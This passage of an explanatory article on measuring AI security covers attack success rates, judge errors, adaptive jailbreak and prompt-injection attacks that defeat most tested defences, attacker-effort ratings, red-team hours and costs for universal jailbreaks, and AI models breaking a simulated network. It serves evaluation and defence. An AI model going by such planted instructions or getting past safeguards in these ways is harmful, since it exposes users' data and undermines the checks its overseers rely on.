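The developers intend the score mainly to help organisations decide what to fix first, as one input among many. A team with 200 open problems and time to fix 20 has to prioritise, and a shared scale lets it explain its priorities to managers and customers. Most of the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed considered CVSS inconsistent but still useful.

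AIVSS also accounts for the application around the model. If the plain writing aid had a flaw with the same CVSS score of 6.0, its lack of tools and autonomy might reduce the factor sum to 1.5. Its score would then be 6.6, or Medium, compared with 7.7 for the mail assistant. When AIVSS raises a score substantially, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. In one of OWASP's examples, manipulation of an assistant's goals scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS.

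However, the ranking is coarse. Seven of OWASP's ten examples are rated Critical and three High, and OWASP says that scores within a band should be treated as equal. Within a single application, AIVSS may rank flaws in the same order as CVSS. If every flaw has the same factor sum, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, the two rankings differ only in ties caused by rounding.

OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025 and treats the results as a form of external validation. The contributors ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, but the goal manipulation example has the lowest score of the ten. This mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, because each example describes only one scenario, but it does mean that the survey result doesn't validate the formula.

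A rough ranking can be good enough for choosing which flaw to work on but too rough for choosing a defence. Suppose the mail assistant's developer is comparing two filters, and one stops 80% of a specified attacker's emails while the other stops 99%. An analyst could reasonably call both strong, and the score would be 5.2 with either. To tell them apart, the developer has to attack both filters and count how many emails get through.

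## What does an attack success rate say about a defence?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal in a given test. A lower ASR suggests a stronger defence, but the tester chooses the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge who decides what counts as success, and each choice can change the ASR by tens of percentage points.

### What the percentage counts

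Despite the name, most published ASRs count goals rather than attacks. The tester takes a list of goals, such as 50 harmful requests, makes up to *K* attempts at each, and counts a goal as reached if any attempt works:

ASR = goals reached at least once in *K* attempts ÷ goals tried

Suppose a tester tries to extract 50 different documents from the mail assistant, with ten attempts at each. If 30 of the 500 attempts succeed and together they extract 20 of the documents, the ASR is 6% per attempt and 40% per goal. Both figures are correct, but comparing one product's per-attempt rate with another's per-goal rate would be meaningless.

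*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter count, treating a goal as reached only if every attempt succeeds. If an attack works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success and a 3% chance that all five succeed. The first figure matters to a thief who needs only one contract, while the second describes how reliable the attack is.

The choice of judge can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three open models. One judge only checked that the response contained no stock refusal phrase, while another, a language model, assessed how specific and convincing the response was. Jailbreaks in less widely used languages scored 96.0% with the first judge and 2.7% with the second, so they ranked first or last of the eight depending on the judge. The researchers then read 50 of the responses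 and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

In that case the phrase check was plainly wrong, but other disagreements are harder to settle. For another jailbreak, the language model counted 56 successes in 150 cases, while a third judge, a trained classifier, counted none. Without reliable labels for the individual responses, nobody can tell which count was closer to the truth.

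### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds under a given threat model, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates future patients' chance of survival. The threat model states what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and what resources, information and constraints they have.

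Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities they estimate are worth comparing. Two-year survival on a new drug, for example, is not worth comparing with three-year survival on the old one. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

Their main example is a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for GCG, the automated attack described earlier. For its own method, the study sampled 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. For GCG, it took a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but comparing these figures can't establish that.

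Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often simply repeating a request works, without any jailbreak. They put 160 requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary randomness setting. None of their 50 requests worked on Llama 2 when tried once, but half worked at least once in 100 tries, according to the language-model judge. Current models may refuse far more consistently, but anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should still show that it succeeds more often than repeating the original request.

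The goals can also make a test invalid. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that only one of the ten requests listed under political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Answering the others doesn't make a model unsafe, but it still raises the ASR.

Judges' mistakes distort comparisons in a way that can be calculated:

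measured ASR = true rate × share of successes the judge recognises + (1 − true rate) × share of failures the judge counts as successes

Suppose attacks succeed against two systems half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured ASR is 46%. For the second, it recognises 90% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured ASR is 60%. The second system looks much weaker, although the two are equally strong.

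When a defence is strong, failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes can outnumber the real successes. If the true attack success rate is 0.1% and the judge counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

Mistakes in a benchmark's design can distort the ASR even more. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, examined Agent Security Bench, which tests whether planted text can make an agent use an attacker's tools. The benchmark added those tools to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the ASR for an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

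### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for a particular defence. Researchers working on altered images learned years ago how much this difference matters. Nasr and colleagues cite Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study of obfuscated gradients and Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 study of adaptive attacks as evidence that variants of known, simple attacks regularly break published defences. They complain that research on language models has gone back to reusing old lists of attacks.

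A static result depends heavily on the list. Agent Threat Rules is an open collection of more than 400 rules for spotting attacks on AI agents, mostly by matching patterns in text. Its recall, the share of attacks it detects, varies enormously between test sets, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*:

| Test set | Recall |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected in the wild (garak) | 98.0% |
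| HackAPrompt | 66.0% |
| All attack types in garak | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 1.3% |
| PromptBench and PromptInject | 0.0% |

Every rule had passed its own tests. The rules catch attacks with a recognisable structure but miss rephrased ones. Part of the spread also comes from scope, since AdvBench consists of harmful requests in plain words, which give a rule for spotting injected instructions little to match. The project deserves credit for publishing the zeros, because a vendor could publish only the first row, which would be accurate but misleading.

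Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 defences, most of which had reported ASRs near zero. The defences added instructions to the prompt, trained the model on known attacks, screened text with a separate detector, or used information hidden from the attacker to check for signs of tampering. The researchers chose an attack suited to each defence, ran it with plenty of computing power and checked the successes by hand. Their ASR was above 90% against most of the 12.

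Some of the results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. These are the results for defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025:

| Defence | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
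| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent a second time) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues say that their figures are not meant to compare defences, so the table is not a ranking. Across the study, they used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, and even within this table they left out some tasks for Protect AI. The attack tests also covered only 80 cases, so the margin of error on a figure like 71% is about ten points, and the gap between 90% and 94% could be due to chance.

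The static test was even less informative for GPT-5 Mini. The model's static ASR was 0% with no defence, so any defence added to it would also have scored 0%. The adaptive attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29, and the best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%. Comparing the crowd with the search favours the crowd, because hundreds of people could each try a scenario while the search had one run.

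The same contest produced low ASRs when Nasr and colleagues counted submissions instead of challenges. On one task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard detector switched on. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. A rate per submission partly measures how participants behaved. They differed in skill, some may have submitted the same thing repeatedly, and the prizes encouraged people who had already succeeded to send in shorter versions.

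Letting attackers adapt can also change which model looks safest. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), GPT-5.4's ASR rose from low single digits with single prompts to nearly 25% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high ASR with single prompts but the lowest of all in conversations, at about 8%.

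### A filter that never failed

One defence did survive sustained adaptive attack in an April 2026 test by Deep, Emmons and colleagues, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, such as an access token, in a model's standing instructions, and a second AI system tried to extract them in rounds of ten attacks, learning from the responses. They tested nine configurations: no defence, six single defences, all six together, and all except the output filter, which is ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the standing instructions.

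After 25 rounds, most of the single defences had leaked a little and none had collapsed. In longer runs, all of them except the output filter leaked most or all of the secrets within 300 rounds. One defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over the first 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277 rounds. With every defence except the output filter combined, there were 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks, none of which scored high enough to contain a complete secret. The output filter had no leaks, either alone or combined with the others. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in this final test, but the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would total 30,000.

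The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. A reworded or encoded secret would have passed the filter, and the scorer would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they do not report how many harmless responses the filter blocked. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

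The result does show that an attacker cannot use a prompt to make ordinary code ignore a rule, which is an advantage over asking the model to protect itself. A filter like this would suit a mail assistant that holds a password it never needs to reveal. It would protect the user's contracts much less well, because the assistant must be able to send a contract to the right person, and the text alone does not show who that is. It would not stop a false summary, which contains no secret to filter.

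### From one attempt to thousands

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A defence that halves the per-attempt chance to 0.5% still leaves a 39% chance over 100 attempts. A defence can therefore look useful when measured on a single attempt but make little difference against a persistent attacker. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports an extreme case with a very small open model. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success was 99.6% without a protective instruction in the prompt and 99.4% with it.

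Repeated attempts were close to independent in that experiment, but often they are not. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, 4.7% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

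The likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success per attempt for half of all goals and no chance for the rest. The average is 5%, but even after 100 attempts the ASR is only about 50%, because the attack never succeeds on the other half. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by estimating how the chance of success varies across requests, instead of using one average. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the chance that every attempt fails can drop exponentially with the number of attempts for a weak model, but drops more slowly for a stronger one.

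An average success rate also does not show whether failures happen together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one successful email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. The earlier figure of 86% for 2,000 emails assumed that the attempts were independent. If all 2,000 emails carry the same text, the attacker may instead have a small chance of compromising nearly every agent and a large chance of compromising none, with the same average success rate.

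Zero successes also leave room for doubt. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with them, set the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* is approximately 3 ÷ *n*

For 15,000 attempts without a success, this gives an upper limit of 0.02% on the true rate. If the true rate were any higher, a test of that length would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. But at a rate of 0.02%, an attacker who sent 2,000 emails would still have a 33% chance of getting at least one contract out.

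The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. In the output filter test, each attack built on earlier ones, so the 15,000 attacks were not independent. It may be fairer to count them as six failed campaigns, which would be compatible with a success rate of up to 39% per campaign. The bound does not cover a new kind of attacker. Willison (2026) makes this point about a public challenge to hack an AI assistant, in which 6,000 attempts failed. He considers the result encouraging but says it gives no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

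A large number of successful attacks can also mislead, because they may all be one attack repeated, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. If a developer trains a detector on 10,000 such examples and tests it on 1,000 more, the test mostly measures whether the detector recognises that one attack.

### How developers report their own models

Several of the system cards in which AI developers published test results in 2026 gave ASRs by number of attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July card for Claude Opus 5, which reported success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%. The best model from another developer, Muse Spark, had 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%. These comparisons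 are better than most because they use the same benchmark and number of attempts for every model.

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are much lower. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an ASR of about 0.05% for attacks by the user and an average of 3.77% for instructions planted in other material. One model therefore has published ASRs of about 0.05%, 3.77% and 20.0%, and none of them is the probability that a particular customer will suffer a breach.

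An attack success rate depends on the setting as much as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. VentureBeat also reports that in a later coding test, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. A stronger attack could explain the difference between 0% and 7.03% in the two coding tests, so these figures don't show that the newer model is less secure at coding.

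The most relevant result for the mail assistant's developer would be one for an agent that reads mail and uses tools. Anthropic tests tool use separately from coding, browsing and operating a computer. It tests Fable 5.1 as users receive it, with a classifier that can pass a request to an older model. A developer who builds on the model without that classifier, or gives it more powerful tools, cannot assume the same ASR.

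Opus 5 also had an ASR of zero across 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample, that result would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar ones. Gray Swan reported that no model was immune in an open contest, where attackers made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Both results can be true, since a model can resist nearly every attack and still be hijacked by a few.

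### The price of a low rate

An assistant that refuses to read any mail has an ASR of zero. A test of a defence should therefore also measure how much useful work the assistant can still do. In the AgentDojo results above, adding the Protect AI detector to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 90% of the time.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, using static attacks:

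| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 27.8% |
| Detector | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| CaMeL (restricts the agent's actions by design) | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer (rewrites what tools return) | 74.1% | 0.0% |

On another benchmark, τ-bench, the detector reduced the ASR from 56.1% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 51.7% to 6.9%. A reader who saw only the ASR would miss this loss.

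The Sanitizer, which the researchers proposed themselves, has the best combination in the table. It is a language model that removes suspicious instructions from mail, web pages and other material before the agent sees them. When the researchers attacked it adaptively on one group of tasks, its ASR rose from zero to 30%. The table therefore gives a fair idea of the Sanitizer's drawbacks, but makes it look more effective against attacks than it is. CaMeL's guarantees come from its design, so its ASR of zero is a different kind of evidence, which a later section discusses.

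A defence can block attacks without reducing useful work. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested defences on Llama 3 70B against planted instructions. Their own method reduced the ASR from 45.5% to 13.95%, while performance without attacks rose slightly, from 55.5% to 58.25%. They also give a combined score, which works out as normal performance multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. A single score makes ranking easy but hides the trade-off between usefulness and security. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and resists 60% of attacks scores 0.54, and so does one that completes 55% and resists 98%. Most companies would prefer one of these agents over the other for an assistant that can send their contracts.

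A filter's main drawback for the mail assistant is likely to be false alarms, because genuine mail greatly outnumbers hostile mail. Suppose 20,000 genuine and 200 hostile emails arrive in a year. One filter stops 80% of the hostile mail and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the genuine mail. A stricter one stops 99% and wrongly blocks 5%. The stricter filter blocks 198 hostile emails and 1,000 genuine ones, so about five in six of its alarms are false.

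If, as in the first section's example, 5% of the hostile emails that get through succeed and each success costs €1,000, the first filter, which lets 40 through, leaves an expected loss of €2,000 a year. The stricter filter lets two through, which reduces the expected loss to €100. It saves €1,900 but blocks 980 more genuine emails, so it is worth using only if each wrongly blocked email costs the user less than about €1.94. An attacker who can rephrase a message until it passes would change the 80% and 99% block rates, and might change which filter is the better choice.

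## Can strength be measured as the effort an attacker needs?

Analysts can describe a defence's strength by the effort an attacker needs to defeat it, including time, skill, money, access and number of attempts. For example, if an attacker can rephrase a message until a filter lets it through, the filter's strength depends on how much rephrasing that takes. Safe makers have long rated their products by attacker effort.

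### Minutes of resistance

UL, an American product-testing organisation, classifies burglary-resistant safes by the kinds of attack they withstand and for how long. The classes run from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6 (UL, 2009). The letters stand for tools, torches and explosives, and the number is the time in minutes. "X6" means that the testers attack the body as well as the door.

Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, describes the test for safes in class TL-30X6. UL's engineers study the blueprints in advance, then attack the safe with drills, power saws, cutting wheels and picking tools. The safe passes if they can't open the door or make a six-square-inch hole all the way through in 30 minutes of work on each side. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take much longer.

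The 30 minutes are meaningful because the test also specifies the attacker's tools and knowledge, the surfaces under attack and what counts as getting in. The rating therefore includes a threat model. The timed test leaves out some attacks, such as carrying the whole safe away and opening it at leisure. To make that harder, the safe must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring instructions.

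### Points for an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, apply the same idea to attacks that take months. Developers state the *attack potential* of the attackers they assume, and evaluators test whether the product resists them. Ruiz Gualda (2009), in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, lists the five factors that make up attack potential. Version 3.1 of the evaluation manual gives these points:

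| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
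| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

An attack that scores 0 to 9 needs Basic attack potential. Scores of 10 to 13 are Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High. The product's rating depends on the easiest attack that works. If that attack needs Moderate potential, the product resists attackers with up to Enhanced-Basic potential.

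An invented example is an encrypted USB drive that erases itself after ten wrong PINs. An expert (6 points) takes a month (4) to find a way around the counter, using public documents (0) and specialised laboratory equipment (4). The expert needs the stolen drive for two weeks, a moderate window of opportunity (4). The total is 18, so the drive resists Enhanced-Basic attackers.

Then somebody publishes instructions. A proficient thief (3) with the same equipment (4) can now do the job in a day (0) and needs the drive for only an afternoon (1). The drive itself hasn't changed, but the total falls to 8, which is too low for any rating.

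The smartcard version of the method partly allows for this. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) rates finding an attack separately from repeating it, then adds the two scores. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, an attack can score up to 6 points for the time needed to find it and up to 10 for the time needed to repeat it. An attack that is still slow to repeat after its method is published therefore keeps much of its score. But an attacker who downloads the instructions only has to repeat the attack, so the total overstates their effort.

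The weights are conventions, as in CVSS, but the method improves on a severity score because the evaluator has to describe an actual route into the product and account for the work it takes. The method is still used in European certification, where ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) is current guidance. EN 17640, a European standard for fixed-time evaluations, also includes attack-potential scoring, according to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022).

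### Work factor in software and machine learning

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder named the *work factor* as a consideration in designing secure computer systems, meaning the effort needed to get around a protection compared with a potential attacker's resources. They also saw that it is hard to measure, mainly because attackers often get in by finding a mistake in the software, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take.

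In 2000, Schudel and Wood proposed measuring the effort an attacker needs by experiment. Their hypothesis, as quoted in Bellevue University course material, was that "adversary work factor is a quantifiable metric" that reveals systems' relative strengths and weaknesses. A keynote by Sanders gives an example of a requirement in this spirit. The system must keep all its critical functions running under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team, a group of hired attackers, that has had three months to plan. It must also stop 95% of attacks from reaching their objectives for 12 hours. How demanding this requirement is depends on how "Class-A" is defined.

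In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed machine-learning systems that had millions of users and to which they had full access. They argued that perfect security is usually impossible, so the aim should be to make attackers use far more resources than the defender does. Even attackers who knew every component and all of a model's parameters seldom succeeded on their first attempt. A system that stops answering after several bad inputs would therefore make an attack harder, though they left how much harder for further research.

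Evtimov and colleagues also pointed to effort that tests of the model alone leave out. An attacker who can upload an image can replace its pixels, but one who wants to fool a camera has to build an object or project a picture. On video, an object that fools the model in one frame may not fool it in the next. The researchers wanted threat models to compare this effort with what the attacker stands to gain.

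A lockout would protect the mail assistant less. It could limit how many emails the stranger sends to one user, but the stranger can practise on their own account and spread the failed attempts over several accounts.

### Expert hours on AI safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now times how long its own red team takes to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works for a range of forbidden requests. The team stops when the method reliably extracts answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

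AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. Breaking the safeguards took 10 minutes of expert time for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. But the testers only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness for the older system, whereas they had to invent an attack for the newer one. Part of the increase therefore comes from the difference between repeating a known attack and inventing a new one. The newer system is still an improvement, because public attacks were no longer enough to break its safeguards.

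In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the red team, said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. A single figure for "the model" would hide most of this variation. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said that the team had broken every model it had tried.

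The hours needed have not clearly risen since. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's then-newest chatbot. In its July system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These tests covered hacking, not biology, so they don't show that safeguards have stopped improving.

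The testers also knew more than an outsider would. For GPT-5.6, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and its verdicts as they came in. In earlier work, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards and switched some protections off so that they could attack the rest one at a time. An equally skilled outsider would probably take longer. The Common Criteria would record that inside knowledge as a separate factor, but AISI's hours don't record it. But the Common Criteria table gives zero points for any attack that takes up to a day, so it would not show any of AISI's fortyfold improvement.

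Anthropic has offered rewards for breaking its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. In a private test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to do so. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody earned the full reward. The prototype they tested also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels to beat. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four beat all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

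The 3,700 hours spent on the public version include the time of everyone who gave up, and the person who found the universal jailbreak may have spent only a small share of them. Comparing that total with the seven hours AISI took to break the other system therefore doesn't show that the public version was about 500 times as hard to break. The payout is also a poor measure of what a jailbreak costs, because Anthropic set the rewards itself and they work out at about $15 per hour, far less than a skilled attacker could earn elsewhere.

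### Dollars per jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimates cost directly. It built software that combines more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. In the test described in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks.

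| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

All four models faced the same attacks, so the gap between them is good evidence that the first two were easier to break with published methods. The exact figures are less reliable. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found is misleading, since an attacker needs only one and many may be minor variants. FAR.AI therefore estimates the cost of finding a single jailbreak.

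Gemini may take even less effort to break than the table suggests, because the report's automated grader made errors. It missed 21 of the 85 Gemini responses that people had labelled harmful, and wrongly flagged 4 of 87 harmless ones. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 68%, and so would not count as universal.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful check on what these prices mean because AISI also attacked the GPT-5.6 system. At an assumed $500 an hour, $14,200 would buy about 28 hours of an expert's time, and AISI's team often needed only hours. The two results are compatible because AISI had inside access, and by the time FAR.AI published, OpenAI had tried to fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported. FAR.AI also left out more complex attacks that adjust to the model's responses. The $14,200 is a bound on the cost of breaking the model with FAR.AI's toolkit,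 but attackers can use other methods.

### When nobody breaks in

If testers fail to break a defence, the test gives only a lower bound on the effort required, and that bound is lower than the hours they spent. Suppose ten testers each work for 40 hours and find nothing. If breaks occur at a constant average rate, the earlier limit for a test with no successes, about 3 ÷ *n*, also works with *n* as the total hours. The result is therefore compatible with a rate as high as three breaks per 400 hours, or about one every 133 hours, which is a third of the total time the testers spent.

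Hours of machine time and hours of expert work are also not interchangeable measures of effort. OpenAI used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one type of graphics processor to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one initially got through the safeguards on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. People at AISI found other universal jailbreaks, often within hours. The 0% result applied only to that one jailbreak, and the machine time didn't indicate how long a human expert would need.

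The measurement is firmer once someone has broken the defence, but it still depends on who was testing. Suppose nine of ten skilled people would need 100 hours to defeat a filter and the tenth would need two. The average is about 90 hours, but if all ten start together, the filter fails after two. If only one of them attacks, it will probably last much longer. FAR.AI's test used half as many expert-guided attacks as random ones, yet the expert-guided attacks produced about six times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok and 13 times as many on Gemini. AISI's break took seven hours, and AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer. Anyone publishing a time should therefore report how many people tried, what experience they had, and the fastest result as well as the average.

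### The second attacker pays less

The USB drive lost its rating because the second thief did not have to repeat the first one's research. The same thing happens when one attacker goes after many victims:

cost per victim = cost of finding the attack ÷ number of victims + cost of each use

If finding an attack on the mail assistant costs €5,000 and each use costs €1, attacking one victim costs €5,001. Attacking 1,000 victims costs €6 per victim. Once the attack is published, anyone can use it for €1 each time until the vendor fixes the weakness.

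Publishing some attacks saves later attackers more effort than publishing others. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a set of tools for testing language models, counts queries, elapsed time and computing operations, and separates the work of finding a prompt from the work of using it. Nearly all the effort in GCG, the automated attack that needs 256,000 queries to find its suffix, goes into the search, and an attacker who copies a finished suffix avoids that work. Best-of-N sampling takes little preparation but many tries each time, so reading about it saves the next attacker much less.

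Some components of FAR.AI's successful attacks came from public forums and code repositories. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a person could find them in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search. A company that hosts its own model can at least block a published attack, but AISI notes that nobody can do this for copies of a model whose parameters are public. For an open model, a long initial search for an attack may therefore only delay attackers.

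### The falling price of skill

Ratings for safes last because burglars' tools improve slowly. Software attackers can now use AI models, which become better and cheaper within months. AISI demonstrated this in December 2026 with Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models began with no login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

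| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Both Astra models cost $10 to $11 per hour, but the newer one was cheaper because it worked faster. The fastest run cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

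The $168 is not the price of breaking into a real company. A set-up error gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to block. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, which a criminal would have to get past first. The target was also an ordinary network, so the result is only indirect evidence about attacks on AI safeguards.

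A rating based on labour costs can quickly go out of date. A defence that took weeks of expert work to break in 2025 may now take only a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, even if the defence itself hasn't changed. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports an estimate by Irregular, a security company, that each successful solution in its tests cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular still saw no successful attack on its fully hardened targets, so cheaper labour doesn't defeat every defence. The NCSC has advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

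### Rating the mail assistant

The stranger specified earlier has one skilled person, a month, €5,000 and 20 emails to one user. Suppose that is just enough for an attack that gets the contract. The Common Criteria factors would rate the attack like this:

| Factor | Points | How well the factor fits |
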